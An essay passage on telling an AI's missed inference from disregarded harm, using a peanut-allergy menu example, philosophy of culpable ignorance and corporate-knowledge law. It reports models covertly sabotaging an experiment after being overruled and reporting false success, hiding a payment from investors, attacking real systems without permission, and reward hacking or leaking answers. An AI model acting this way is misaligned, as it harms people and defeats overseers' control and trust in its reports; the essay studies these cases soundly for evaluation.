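Shi found that the model had learned to say the new country but often still treated the phrase "that person's country" as the old one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the internal state at such phrases was closer to the new answer than to the old one in only 38% of the questions. Replacing that state with the model's own representation of the new answer roughly doubled accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions, to about 54%. So the model could answer a direct question with the new country while still using the old one in the next step of reasoning.

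Qwen2.5's accuracy on the two-hop questions rose from 30% to 71% with a training method that made the phrase resemble the model's reading of the new answer. Whether the second hop can use a fact therefore depends partly on how the model learned it. But the linking items in these questions were real, and the models already knew them, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for Russ, whose spouse was invented.

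### Objections to fragmentation

An access table allows an agent to miss conclusions, but each of its rows is still a coherent body of information that includes everything it entails. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that this brings back logical omniscience on a smaller scale. Suppose that, in one row, an agent knows that two sentences are true and knows a few simple rules of inference. If applying a rule once leads to a third sentence, the agent already knows in the same row that the third is true. The same holds for each further step, so the agent knows every conclusion the rules can reach, including some far too complex for an ordinary person to work out.

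A defender of the theory could say that people never have the premises and the rules available together. Bjerring and Tang call this extreme fragmentation and find it implausible. Under extreme fragmentation, someone might know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, yet be unable to conclude that it does. If that could happen with any inference, however simple, the theory could not explain how people reason at all.

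Elga and Rayo try to avoid both results by requiring agents to see only the obvious connections between sentences they are attending to. Bjerring and Tang reply that this doesn't stop the chain. If someone is attending to two sentences and to the claim that both are true, it is hard to see why they couldn't also reach a slightly longer combination of the same sentences.

Extreme fragmentation is less of a problem for the theory in the Russ example. The row for the direct two-hop question can't contain both facts, because it would then contain the conclusion. The theory therefore implies that at least one fact was unavailable to the model while it answered, which is believable for facts it learned separately through fine-tuning. This is harder to believe about DeepSeek V3, which sometimes got the sum of two recalled numbers wrong even though researchers could still read both numbers in its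 internal state. A defender of the theory can reply that the model couldn't use what the researchers could read, but if the only evidence for this is the wrong total, the explanation is circular.

Soysal (2022) raises a similar problem with chess in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*. A player can have the rules and the position of every piece in mind for the single task of winning and still not see the winning move. It seems arbitrary to insist that the player's information must be divided.

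Onofri (2025), in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, proposes to explain such failures by limits on how a system processes its representations. The proposal starts from another of Stalnaker's machines, which receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Their results together determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't act on this until a third component compares them. On this view, a system has access to information for a particular behavior in a particular condition if it is disposed to make that behavior depend on the information.

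Onofri then describes a machine that checks whether one formula follows from another by transforming the first step by step until its time runs out. It can get from formula 1 to formula 2, and from formula 2 to formula 3, but it doesn't have time to get from 1 to 3, even though it has the rules and isn't divided into fragments.

This proposal describes two-hop failures well when a network seems to run out of layers, but it needs a detailed account of how the particular system works. Onofri doesn't offer one for human minds and has no general rule for deciding which kinds of access amount to belief.

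The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *Logical omniscience* (2026) that the fragmentation models he knows don't explain why people can often put two or three facts together and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight. A weak chess player may allow checkmate in two moves even though each step in an explanation of the mistake would be familiar. Schwarz thinks memory stores information in many formats, and the difficulty is often in retrieving it in the format the task needs. Shi's results look like an example, since the models could output the new country's name but didn't have it in a form the next hop could use.

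The limit can be lower for language models than for people. Some models often fail to combine two facts, and failures become more common as the number of facts grows. An access table can record these results in separate rows, but it doesn't predict where failures will start. An evaluator who has tested an assistant on two facts can't use the table to infer how the assistant will handle the four or more that make satay dangerous for Ruth.

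These objections are about what a row contains and why, but rows are still needed. Onofri also defines access relative to a condition and a behavior, and Schwarz treats the problem as one of access to information the agent already has. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to decide whether fragmentation is the right explanation before asking what information the assistant could access when it wrote the menu.

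### The condition in which the model acted

Elga and Rayo judge an agent's choices by the row for the condition it is in at the time. Their rule is that the agent should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is found by weighting how good or bad each possible outcome would be by its probability in that row.

Suppose the assistant values the money saved by serving satay at 1 and counts making a guest ill as a loss of 100. While writing the menu, it doesn't connect Ruth with the sauce, and from the information it can use, it estimates a 0.5% chance of illness. The expected value of serving satay is 1 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, so it serves the satay. If the host asks whether satay is safe for Ruth, the assistant makes the connection and its estimate rises to 95%. The expected value is now 1 − 0.95 × 100 = −94, so it recommends another dish. The assistant's values, including a strong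 desire not to harm anyone, are the same in both cases.

The relevant row for step 4 is the one the model was in when it acted, not one an investigator creates by asking about the danger later. The argument uses step 4 to explain the menu as a choice to accept a known danger, and information that became accessible only after someone asked can't have informed that choice.

Investigators often rely on what a model says when asked about its conduct. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. It argues that these models understood what users wanted, partly because they disavow cheating when asked. Their answers show what they can tell when the subject is cheating, but are weaker evidence of what they could tell while working on the code. If a model wrote, before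 exploiting the bug, that the user wouldn't want this, that would be evidence of what it could tell during the work. When a user asked, Opus 4.5 admitted that its work was incomplete, but this too is weaker evidence of what it could tell before the question.

The investigator's choice of which run to question also matters. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model, defined by its weights, from an instance, which is the model plus the text it is working from. In the paper's examples, runs that continued from the same written reasoning gave more similar probabilities than runs that began with the same prompt but reasoned differently. Two instances of the assistant could therefore start with the same guest list but have different information available when they chose the main course. Asking about satay in a new conversation tests a different instance, while asking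 in the original one keeps the earlier text but adds a question that puts Ruth and satay together.

Later questions can still show that the assistant had the separate facts, and a wrong answer may reveal that it lacked one. The rule doesn't always favor the assistant. If the assistant kept peanuts out of every dish for Ruth but couldn't say why, it would be like the inarticulate chess player, and its menus would be better evidence of what it knew than its answers.

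### Does the rule excuse too much?

The rule differs from the way people usually talk about knowledge. Suppose a host spends the morning warning the caterers about Ruth's allergy, then absent-mindedly hands her a satay skewer that evening. Most people would say the host knew it was dangerous. Elga and Rayo could agree, since they attribute beliefs based on the whole table. But under the rule, only what the host could access at the moment of serving counts, and that may not have included the danger.

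The ordinary description and the rule are compatible here. It is fair to tell a careless host, "You knew she was allergic," but that doesn't show that the host was willing to make Ruth ill. Step 5 concerns intent, so it requires the narrower kind of knowledge.

A more serious worry is that a defender could excuse any harmful act by citing the act itself. The assistant served satay, they could say, so the danger must have been inaccessible in that exact condition. But an access table predicts what an agent will do only when combined with what the agent wants. The same menu could come from an assistant that couldn't see the danger and wanted to protect Ruth, or from one that saw it and cared more about the budget, so the evaluator can't fill in the row from this menu alone. The row has to cover similar menu requests, including those in which every dish costs the same.

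The hardest cases arise when an agent's own habits keep information out of reach. An assistant under pressure to cut costs might learn never to consider allergies while planning a menu, because considering them leads to more expensive dishes. Information about the danger would then be out of reach every time it acted, so under the rule it would not count as having knowingly served any of those dangerous menus.

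Elga and Rayo have a partial answer, because they treat further thinking as a choice in its own right. In one example, Watson can pay £5 for a bet that will pay £100 if a complicated logical sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but he can't see this at first. He can accept, refuse or stop to think, and thinking is the best choice if the information he already has suggests that it is likely enough to help. By the same reasoning, an assistant that suspects a problem with the guest list should check it before choosing the satay. But if nothing accessible to the assistant suggests a problem, it has no reason to check under this theory. An assistant that has learned never to think about allergies may have no such suspicion, in which case neither serving the satay nor failing to check would be a fault under the theory.

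## When failing to draw a conclusion is a fault

On Elga and Rayo's theory, an assistant with no sign of a problem has no reason to check for one. But suppose Ruth's peanut allergy was plain on the guest list, and the assistant chose the menu without comparing the dishes with the allergies, though it had room to do so in a sentence or two of written reasoning. Most people would blame a human caterer for not checking, even one who never realized that Ruth was in danger. Philosophers disagree about whether such blame is fair, and American courts have faced a similar question about a bank.

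### What a wrongdoer must have been aware of

The strictest view comes from the philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, who think that ignorance usually excuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
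2. People can't simply choose what to believe, so they are to blame for ignorance only if it resulted from an earlier act or omission for which they are to blame, such as throwing away a safety booklet unread.
3. If they didn't realize that the earlier act was wrong, they are to blame for it only if they are to blame for that ignorance too, and so on.
4. The chain must therefore end in something they did while believing that, all things considered, they shouldn't.

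The belief in the last step has to be occurrent, meaning the person has it consciously in mind at the time. Rosen thinks we can never be confident that anyone has met this condition. In *The Epistemic Condition*, Miller gives the example of someone who believes it is wrong to lie to a partner but decides in the moment that this particular lie is harmless.

An agent that holds both premises but never combines them isn't aware of the danger. By this argument it has an excuse, unless it earlier skipped a check it believed it should make. For a language model, we would have to look for that earlier act in the same run. For example, the assistant might have written "I should compare the dishes with the allergies, but I'll leave it" before it turned to the menu. If it wrote nothing like that, we would have to trace its ignorance back to its training, where the developer made the choices.

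Many philosophers find the demand for conscious belief too strict. A babysitter who lets an infant's allergy slip their mind and serves the wrong food seems to be at fault. These philosophers therefore accept dispositional beliefs, which people hold even when they aren't thinking about them. But the babysitter had learned what the infant couldn't eat, while the assistant may never have formed any belief about satay and Ruth. It had dispositional beliefs about the allergy and the sauce. To credit it with the conclusion as well, we would need premise 3, the closure principle that the host's argument already depends on.

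Others, including Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, hold that people can be responsible for forgetting something if they knew they were running a risk of forgetting it. An agent can recognize this kind of risk without drawing the conclusion it is missing. If the assistant wrote that two guests had allergies and then chose dishes without considering their ingredients, it may have recognized that not checking them was dangerous, even though it missed the danger of the satay.

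### Blame without awareness

The philosopher George Sher rejects the assumption that blame requires awareness. McChesney and Doucet (2019), in *Culpable Ignorance and Mental Disorders*, explain that Sher calls it the "searchlight view" because it holds people responsible only for what their awareness lights up. In his best-known example, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. This normally takes a few minutes, but a dispute at the school keeps her there for hours. She forgets the dog and returns to find it unconscious. Sher thinks she is to blame, even though she bore the dog no ill will and did nothing wrong when she left it for what should have been a short time.

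On his account, people who unknowingly do wrong are responsible if they had evidence that the act was wrong, their failure to recognize this fell below some applicable standard, and their own attitudes, dispositions and traits caused the failure. Capacitarians, who hold views of this kind, blame agents for missing what they could and should have noticed. Miller lists drawing an inference among the relevant abilities. Capacitarians are therefore the most likely to fault an agent that holds both premises but never combines them. Such an agent already has all the evidence, and the step it missed may be very short.

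It is harder to say when an agent could have taken that step. Sher says it could have if it would have done so in an appropriate range of other situations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the verdict then depends on the range. Alessandra might nearly always remember the dog on a normal day but rarely in the middle of a crisis. An evaluator can measure how often a model succeeds, but still has to choose the situations. A model that always fails a question when it answers immediately may succeed when it reasons in writing first. A low success rate also doesn't prove inability, because an agent with a good memory may seldom use it for things it doesn't care about.

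McChesney and Doucet object that Sher's account implies that people are blameworthy for the effects of mental disorders. An intellectual disability can make it harder to draw inferences from evidence, and because it is a lasting trait of the person, ignorance that results from it can meet Sher's conditions. The same problem arises with language models. If a network's upper layers never learned to look up the second fact in a two-hop question, its own traits cause the failure. Capacitarians can reply that the standard should depend on what the agent is capable of, as they generally hold. This would excuse both the person and the network, but the verdict would then rest on a measurement of ability, and the point about traits would add little.

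Other philosophers ask what a failure reveals about the agent's concern for other people, which they call its quality of will. Angela Smith argues that forgetting a friend's birthday can be blameworthy if it shows a lack of care for the friend. By this standard Alessandra is probably not to blame, since she forgot the dog because of a crisis, not indifference. An agent that never combined its two premises would be at fault only if the omission reflected too little concern for the person at risk.

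Critics reply that this is unfair to agents that had no chance to turn out better. Miller imagines someone who came into existence a moment ago already believing that certain people are fit for slavery. If only quality of will matters, this person is as blameworthy for the belief as someone who deliberately cultivated it. Language models are in a similar position, since they don't choose their training. But a developer who wants to repair a model doesn't have to decide whether blaming it would be fair. For that purpose, quality of will is the most useful of these ideas because it distinguishes a model that couldn't draw the conclusion from one that gave the guest's safety too little weight.

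### The bank and its tellers

The problem of separate premises is literal in companies, because one employee may know one fact and a colleague another. The leading American case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. At the time, banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller two to four checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received a single sum of more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

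A jury convicted the bank of willfully failing to report. The trial judge had told the jury to consider the bank as an institution, and had said that "its knowledge is the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees." Under this instruction, if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communications. The First Circuit upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their employees and should not escape liability just because no single employee knew enough to see what the information meant.

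The judge treated intent separately. Even if the bank's combined knowledge covered the whole requirement, the jury also had to find either that an employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. In judging indifference, the jury was to consider, among other things, the bank's efforts to inform its staff about the law and check that they followed it.

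The case is a weaker example of divided knowledge than its reputation suggests. According to the court's opinion, McDonough gave all the checks to one teller each time. Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, instead describes separate tellers who each cashed some of the checks, and Elliott gives a similar account in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*. There was also evidence that the two head tellers knew about both his withdrawals and the duty to report. A former teller testified that one of them had deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury acquitted both head tellers of the charges against them personally, but if that testimony was right, at least one employee had put the facts together and disregarded the result.

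Later courts have mostly been unwilling to convict a company by adding up what its employees knew. Diamantis reports that most federal appeals courts still look for one employee with all the guilty knowledge, and that the Fifth Circuit rejected the collective approach in 2010. Elliott, by contrast, calls the doctrine widely adopted but rarely used. Both describe the worry that the doctrine can turn an innocent or careless failure to communicate into a knowing crime. In Elliott's example, an employee of a tax firm unknowingly files a return containing false information while a colleague who knew it was false is out sick. Under the broadest reading of the doctrine, the firm could be guilty of knowingly filing a false return, although nobody there meant to file one.

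### Pooling facts and drawing inferences

Diamantis argues that courts have confused pooling employees' knowledge with drawing conclusions from it. Suppose someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asks whether you have at least five dollars. You have all the information you need, but you don't know the answer until you add up the amounts and get $4.94. Now suppose tellers at two branches each give the same customer $5,500, and a third employee knows the $10,000 reporting threshold. Pooling their knowledge gives the bank three facts but not the conclusion that it must file a report, because someone still has to add the two amounts and compare the total with the threshold.

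A court that attributes the conclusion as well is applying a form of closure. Diamantis points out that with no limit on which inferences count, the company becomes logically omniscient. He proposes attributing an inference to a company only if it isn't too distant from what the employees know. The distance depends on effort, measured by what it would cost the company to run a system that gathers the facts and draws the conclusion, and on obviousness, measured by how many similar companies have such a system. He would have a court find that the company knew the conclusion only if the inference was nearly effortless and a large majority of similar companies were in a position to make it. He makes the test this strict so that mere negligence won't count as knowledge.

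Both measures have rough equivalents for a language model. Effort could be the amount of written reasoning a model needs to reach the conclusion, and obviousness could be the share of comparable models that draw it under the same conditions. The danger to Ruth would probably count as close on both measures, at least for a strong model that could reason in writing. For a model that had to answer immediately, even a conclusion from two facts might be distant.

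However, this test can't establish step 4, the claim that the assistant knew its menu was harmful. Diamantis designed it to help courts decide when to treat a company as knowing something, even if no employee had drawn the conclusion. That may be good policy, because it gives companies a reason to build better systems. But the inference to bad intent in step 5 depends on the assistant having seen the danger and gone ahead. A short inferential distance shows only that the assistant could easily have seen the danger.

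A network is like a bank in one important respect. Both can contain all the premises in separate places without containing the conclusion, and listing the premises together doesn't produce it. Written reasoning works a little like a memo between departments.

But a teller is a person, who can understand a fact, worry about it and mention it to a colleague. A layer of a network can do none of these things, so it has no guilty state of mind to attribute to the whole model. A bank also has managers who decide how its employees share information. The assistant didn't design its own layers, and it may not have controlled whether it could reason before answering. If a catering firm switched off written reasoning to save money and never added an allergy check, any organizational indifference was the firm's. The comparison is closer when a model can decide how long to reason and what to look up,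 because it then has some of the control that the bank's managers had.

### Inability, carelessness and avoidance

In another of Diamantis's examples, a gas pipeline explodes. The office staff knew the safety standards and the field crew knew how the company was running the pipeline, but nobody knew both. A technical fault that no one could have known about may have disrupted their communications. Executives may instead have seen that the two groups needed to talk but decided it would cost too much. Or an executive may have cut off communication between them to protect the company from prosecution. The employees were equally ignorant in each case, but the company's part in their ignorance was very different.

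A model's missed inferences fall into much the same categories. The model may have been unable to draw the conclusion under the conditions in which it acted. It may have been careless, failing to check even though the stakes were evident and it could have reasoned about them. Or it may have avoided the inference because of what would follow from it. These categories describe what caused the failure, which a developer needs to know to prevent the next one, and they do not require the model to be morally responsible.

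An AI's failure to draw a conclusion should be classed as incompetence if the AI was unable to draw it. The catering firm's assistant, for example, was trying to plan a good dinner but may have been unable to connect Ruth's allergy with the "number four" sauce. A more capable model, or the same model reasoning in writing, should be more likely to make the connection.

Motivated avoidance should be classed with intent, even though the model never reaches the conclusion. Miller describes a bookkeeper called Tamias, who notices suspicious entries in a shipping company's accounts. It occurs to him that the company may be smuggling something, but he pushes the thought away and doesn't investigate. Tamias doesn't know that the company is trafficking people. Miller thinks his ignorance makes him less blameworthy, but it doesn't excuse him. American criminal law has a similar rule, called willful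 blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it.

An assistant would resemble Tamias if it wrote that the satay might be a problem for someone, noted that the alternatives cost more, and moved on without checking. It would be using its reasoning to keep to the budget at the expense of the host's other wishes. Greater ability wouldn't correct this, and might make the assistant better at avoiding unwelcome facts. A developer who insisted on proof that the assistant knew about Ruth would mistake the failure for incompetence.

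Avoidance that the model learned in training is harder to classify. An assistant that learned never to think about allergies, because cheap menus earned it higher scores, has no suspicion to push away. It is more like the pipeline workers after the executive had cut them off from each other, with the training process in the executive's role. Diamantis notes that the usual rule on willful ignorance doesn't cover such a case, because the executive kept other people ignorant. It would be a stretch to say this assistant is hiding anything from itself. But for choosing a repair, its avoidance is closer to an intent failure, because the habit persists by producing cheap menus, even though this puts guests at risk, and the developer has to change what training rewards.

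Carelessness is the difficult category. Suppose the guest list mentioned Ruth's allergy, but the assistant wrote two pages of reasoning about the season and the wine and never checked the dishes against the allergies. Suppose also that satay was no cheaper than the alternatives, so the assistant gained nothing by missing the danger.

There is a good case for calling this incompetence. The assistant would have dropped the satay if it had noticed the problem, so it seems to have had the right aim. Knowing when to check is a skill, and conscientious people sometimes fail at it, as Alessandra did. Christiano's definition of alignment also supports this view, if the assistant was trying to help.

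The argument for calling it an intent failure is that trying to keep someone safe takes more than hoping they will be. A doctor who prescribes a drug without opening the patient's chart may sincerely hope that the patient recovers. But a doctor who was really trying to keep the patient safe would have looked, especially if the chart was on the desk and a mistake could be fatal. Similarly, a host who asks for a dinner wants one that won't hurt the guests, and an assistant that spends two pages on wine and none on allergies isn't trying very hard to provide one. The assistant was able to draw the conclusion, so there is no reason to expect that more ability alone would solve the problem.

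The knew-better test doesn't settle whether the careless assistant has an intent failure. If a latent ability to tell what the host wanted counts as knowing better, the assistant fails the test and has an intent failure. If the assistant must have been able to use that information while writing the menu, the answer depends on whether its two pages of reasoning count as an opportunity to work out what the host wanted.

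Carelessness is better labeled separately from incompetence and bad intent, because it needs a different fix. A careless assistant needs to check more often when a mistake could hurt someone, and the developer can train it to do so or add an automatic check. A developer who calls the failure incompetence may instead wait for a stronger model, although this one could already draw the conclusion. If the developer calls it bad intent, they may treat the assistant as an untrusted insider, although it would have acted on the danger as soon as it noticed it.

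A separate label shouldn't excuse every missed check. If the assistant recalculates the budget after each change but never looks at the allergies, it is able to check its work but does so selectively. The host may have caused this by stressing the budget and mentioning the allergies only once. If not, the pattern suggests the assistant gives the guests' safety less weight than the host does, and the developer should treat it as a possible intent failure.

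## Telling a missed inference from a disregarded one

A developer needs evidence besides the menu to tell whether the assistant couldn't see the danger to Ruth, didn't check for it, or disregarded it. How much that evidence proves depends on how often an honest assistant would make the same mistake.

### How much one failure shows

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before seeing the menu, an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that the assistant has bad intent, meaning that it would knowingly endanger a guest to save money. Suppose too that an assistant with bad intent would certainly put the satay on the menu. Out of 1,000 assistants, 50 would have bad intent, and all 50 would write the dangerous menu.

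If the 950 honest assistants miss the inference 40% of the time, 380 of them will write it too. Only 50 of the 430 dangerous menus, or about 12%, then come from bad intent. If honest assistants miss the inference 1% of the time, they produce only 9.5 dangerous menus on average, and the share from bad intent is 50 out of 59.5, or about 84%. In general:

probability of bad intent after one failure = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × m)

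Here p is the probability of bad intent before the failure, and m is the rate at which honest assistants miss the inference. The formula assumes that bad intent always leads to the failure. An assistant with bad intent might serve the satay only half the time, which would make the failure weaker evidence of bad intent.

| Honest miss rate | If bad intent always causes the failure | If it does so half the time |
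|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12% | 6% |
| 10% | 34% | 21% |
| 1% | 84% | 72% |

The evaluator can estimate the honest miss rate with matched harmless questions, which have the same two-step structure but give the model no reason to get them wrong. For example, suppose Omar loves coconut and one of the curries contains it. The evaluator can check whether the assistant gives Omar that curry when the host asks for a dish that each guest will enjoy. If the assistant nearly always makes such connections, its failure to account for Ruth's allergy is less likely to be an honest miss.

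Establishing a low miss rate takes many questions. An assistant that gets 20 out of 20 right could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, and at that rate one failure raises the probability of bad intent only to 27%. The evaluator would need about 300 right answers in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. Even if its overall rate is that low, the assistant might be unusually bad at connecting satay with peanuts.

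The presence of harm can also change how a model understands a task. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), a post by researchers who study why models behave badly, describes work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model often treated test environments as puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or as simulations without consequences. A harmless question might not trigger that misunderstanding, so answering it correctly wouldn't rule the misunderstanding out.

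The 5% starting figure is a matter of judgment. The same post lists ten cases of worrying behavior that turned out to have a benign explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results to replace damaging claims about Anthropic, apparently because it took the claims for an attempt to hijack its instructions. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour*, from the UK AI Security Institute, also notes that behavior that looks concerning often has possible innocent explanations. Both support a low starting figure, but the ten cases were chosen to illustrate benign explanations, so they can't be used to estimate how common bad intent is. With a starting figure of 20%, one failure would raise the probability to 38% at the higher miss rate and 96% at the lower one.

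### Why repeating the question may not help

An evaluator might run the same request five times. If honest assistants miss the inference 40% of the time and the runs are independent, an honest assistant would fail all five only about 1% of the time. Five failures would therefore raise the probability of bad intent from 5% to about 84%.

But the misses may be systematic. Suppose honest assistants always miss the inference on 40% of questions and never miss it on the rest. An honest assistant that fails a question once will then fail it every time, so the probability of bad intent stays at 12% however often the question is repeated. Opus 4.5's 128 failures in 128 attempts at the harder Euler question look systematic in this way. Changing the guests and dishes gives more information than repeating one request, unless every version depends on a skill the model lacks.

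It is therefore a mistake to treat consistency as a sign of intent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, come close to doing so when they divide models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, when all errors are systematic, to 1, when they are all random. They call the systematic case analogous to the classic misalignment risk, in which an AI consistently pursues the wrong goal.

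Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their errors varied. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy tasks, but not on hard ones. The researchers take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for.

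A simple version of their measure shows why it can't identify intent. Each run scores 1 if the model fails and 0 if it succeeds. If the model fails a fraction f of the time, its average squared error is f, its squared bias is f², and its variance is f(1 − f). Its incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is 1 − f. Opus 4.5 failed the Euler question in every run, so its incoherence is 0. That is supposed to indicate a misaligned goal, but the model had no evident reason to get the answer wrong.

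An error can also be intended without being systematic. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a set of case studies published by Anthropic, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated job at an AI laboratory. The model secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. Its incoherence for covert sabotage is therefore 0.45, although its reasoning in at least one of those runs described a deliberate plan. Whether an error is systematic therefore doesn't settle whether it was intended.

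Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined right answer and reveals little about hidden objectives. The method is more useful for predicting whether a failure will recur. A developer can reduce errors that vary between runs by combining the answers, but this won't remove an error that appears in every run.

### The model's written reasoning

The strongest evidence that a model drew an inference and disregarded it would be the conclusion itself, written down before the model acted. Lynch and colleagues found something like this in the Gemini case. Gemini had objected to the experiment, and the project lead had told it the decision was final. It reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would probably restart it, and wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It then altered the experiment's inputs so that the run would have no effect, and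 reported success. Gemini clearly understood that the team didn't want this.

Reasoning that never mentions the conclusion is harder to interpret. In another simulation, GPT-5.5 helped a founder called Marcus close his startup. The company's files showed a $35,000 payment to Marcus, and an investor had asked why the final distribution seemed low. At Marcus's request, GPT-5.5 drafted a reply that left out the payment, then removed the payment from a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud.

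Lynch and colleagues ask whether models in such cases failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and went ahead. They argue that GPT-5.5 had enough information to recognize it, partly because in another run of the same scenario it refused to send the investors a misleading figure. The refusal shows that the model could recognize the harm under similar conditions, but not that it did so in the run where it altered the file. In that run, it may have been careless and never tried to connect the payment with the investor's question, though it could have.

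GPT-5.5 did refuse when Marcus asked it to rewrite old board minutes to suggest that the board had approved the payment. This doesn't settle the matter either, because a request to invent an approval is suspicious in itself, whereas the model would have had to combine several documents to see what was wrong with the earlier requests.

A model can also deny the conclusion in its written reasoning, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the security incident where it called the real internet a simulation. In its July account, Anthropic took such statements as evidence of what its models believed. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

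One reason for the change was an experiment in which other instances of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. They judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model could recognize the evidence but usually interpreted it in a way that let it continue.

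The comparison has the same weakness as asking the assistant separately about Ruth and about satay. The other instances had to say whether each item looked real, while the original model was working on a long task and wasn't asked. But inattention doesn't explain the whole difference. In 72% of its actions, the original model's reasoning described what it saw as part of the simulation, so it had often reached a wrong conclusion.

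### Asking the model in the same context

An evaluator can also stop a run just before the harmful act and ask the model for the conclusion. In the dinner example, the evaluator would stop the assistant before the main course and ask whether any of the dishes it was considering could hurt a guest. The question may lead the assistant to the answer, so a right answer shows only that the assistant could reach the conclusion when asked. A wrong answer might mean that the assistant missed the inference or that it is lying.

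Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its harmful plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15% within a couple of hundred actions and later to almost zero, then partly recovered near the end. Anthropic takes the early answers as a sign that the model knowingly did something potentially harmful. They show at least that the model could easily see this possibility when it made the decision.

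The model also admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was private (27% of the time, compared with 13% normally). When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. If the model had failed to consider the possibility of harm, it should have changed course more often after stating it.

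Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name closely matched that of its fictional target. Asked about the incident, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but also said 75% of the time that it had permission. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's working systems, the model always conceded that it had none.

This looks more like a missed inference. Opus 4.7 had recognized that the company was real, but apparently hadn't considered whether anyone had authorized the attack until a question raised the issue. When Anthropic reran key moments without asking, the model questioned ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. But the second question was leading, and a model may agree with an evaluator who seems to expect agreement.

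### Stating the conclusion outright

If the assistant only missed the inference, it should drop the satay once it is given the conclusion. The evaluator can test this by adding "Satay would make Ruth seriously ill" to the prompt and running the request again. If the assistant still puts satay on the menu, a missed inference is no longer a good explanation.

It is less clear what to conclude if the assistant drops the satay. It may have been unaware of the danger, or it may have known and stopped because the sentence showed that someone else knew too. It might also have taken the sentence as an order. Anthropic's tests with Opus 4.7 illustrate the problem. The table shows how often the model acted against the real company when Anthropic replayed the transcript with different additions.

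| What Anthropic added | Replays in which the model acted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was a real business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, as we would expect if the model already knew it was. The notice about permission supplied the conclusion the model seemed to have missed, and most of the remaining actions only read information. The operator's note is weaker evidence of what the model had missed, since even a model that knew it had no permission might obey a direct order.

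The results for Mythos 5 are more troubling. At one decision point, stronger evidence that its surroundings were real raised the share of replays in which the model said they were or might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time with or without the stronger evidence. Telling it outright that the system was live on the public internet did stop it from carrying out the original plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 seems to have been willing to accept a risk of real harm that it had acknowledged, but not to proceed when the harm was certain. This isn't a missed inference, though it also falls well short of wanting to do harm.

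Where the statement appears also matters. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were within the task's limits just before a harmful step, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped only 40% of the time. So if the evaluator mentions the danger of satay at the top of a long prompt and the assistant serves it anyway, the assistant may have lost track of the warning. The evaluator should repeat the test with the warning just before the assistant chooses the main course.

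Another version of the test makes the model state the conclusion itself. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a task in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to write instructions to make a weaker model better at mathematics. It often cheated by including the answers to the practice problems. It stopped when the software required it to note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post attributes the original behavior to poor judgment, but a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if it had to record it. A useful control would require notes on something unrelated, such as spelling, to see whether record-keeping alone changes the behavior.

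### Changing the incentive

Bad intent needs a motive, so harm that comes from it should vary with what the assistant stands to gain. The evaluator can run the dinner request three times, with satay as the cheapest dish, the same price as the others, and the most expensive. The inference about Ruth is the same each time. If the assistant endangers her much more often when satay is cheapest, the budget is influencing the result.

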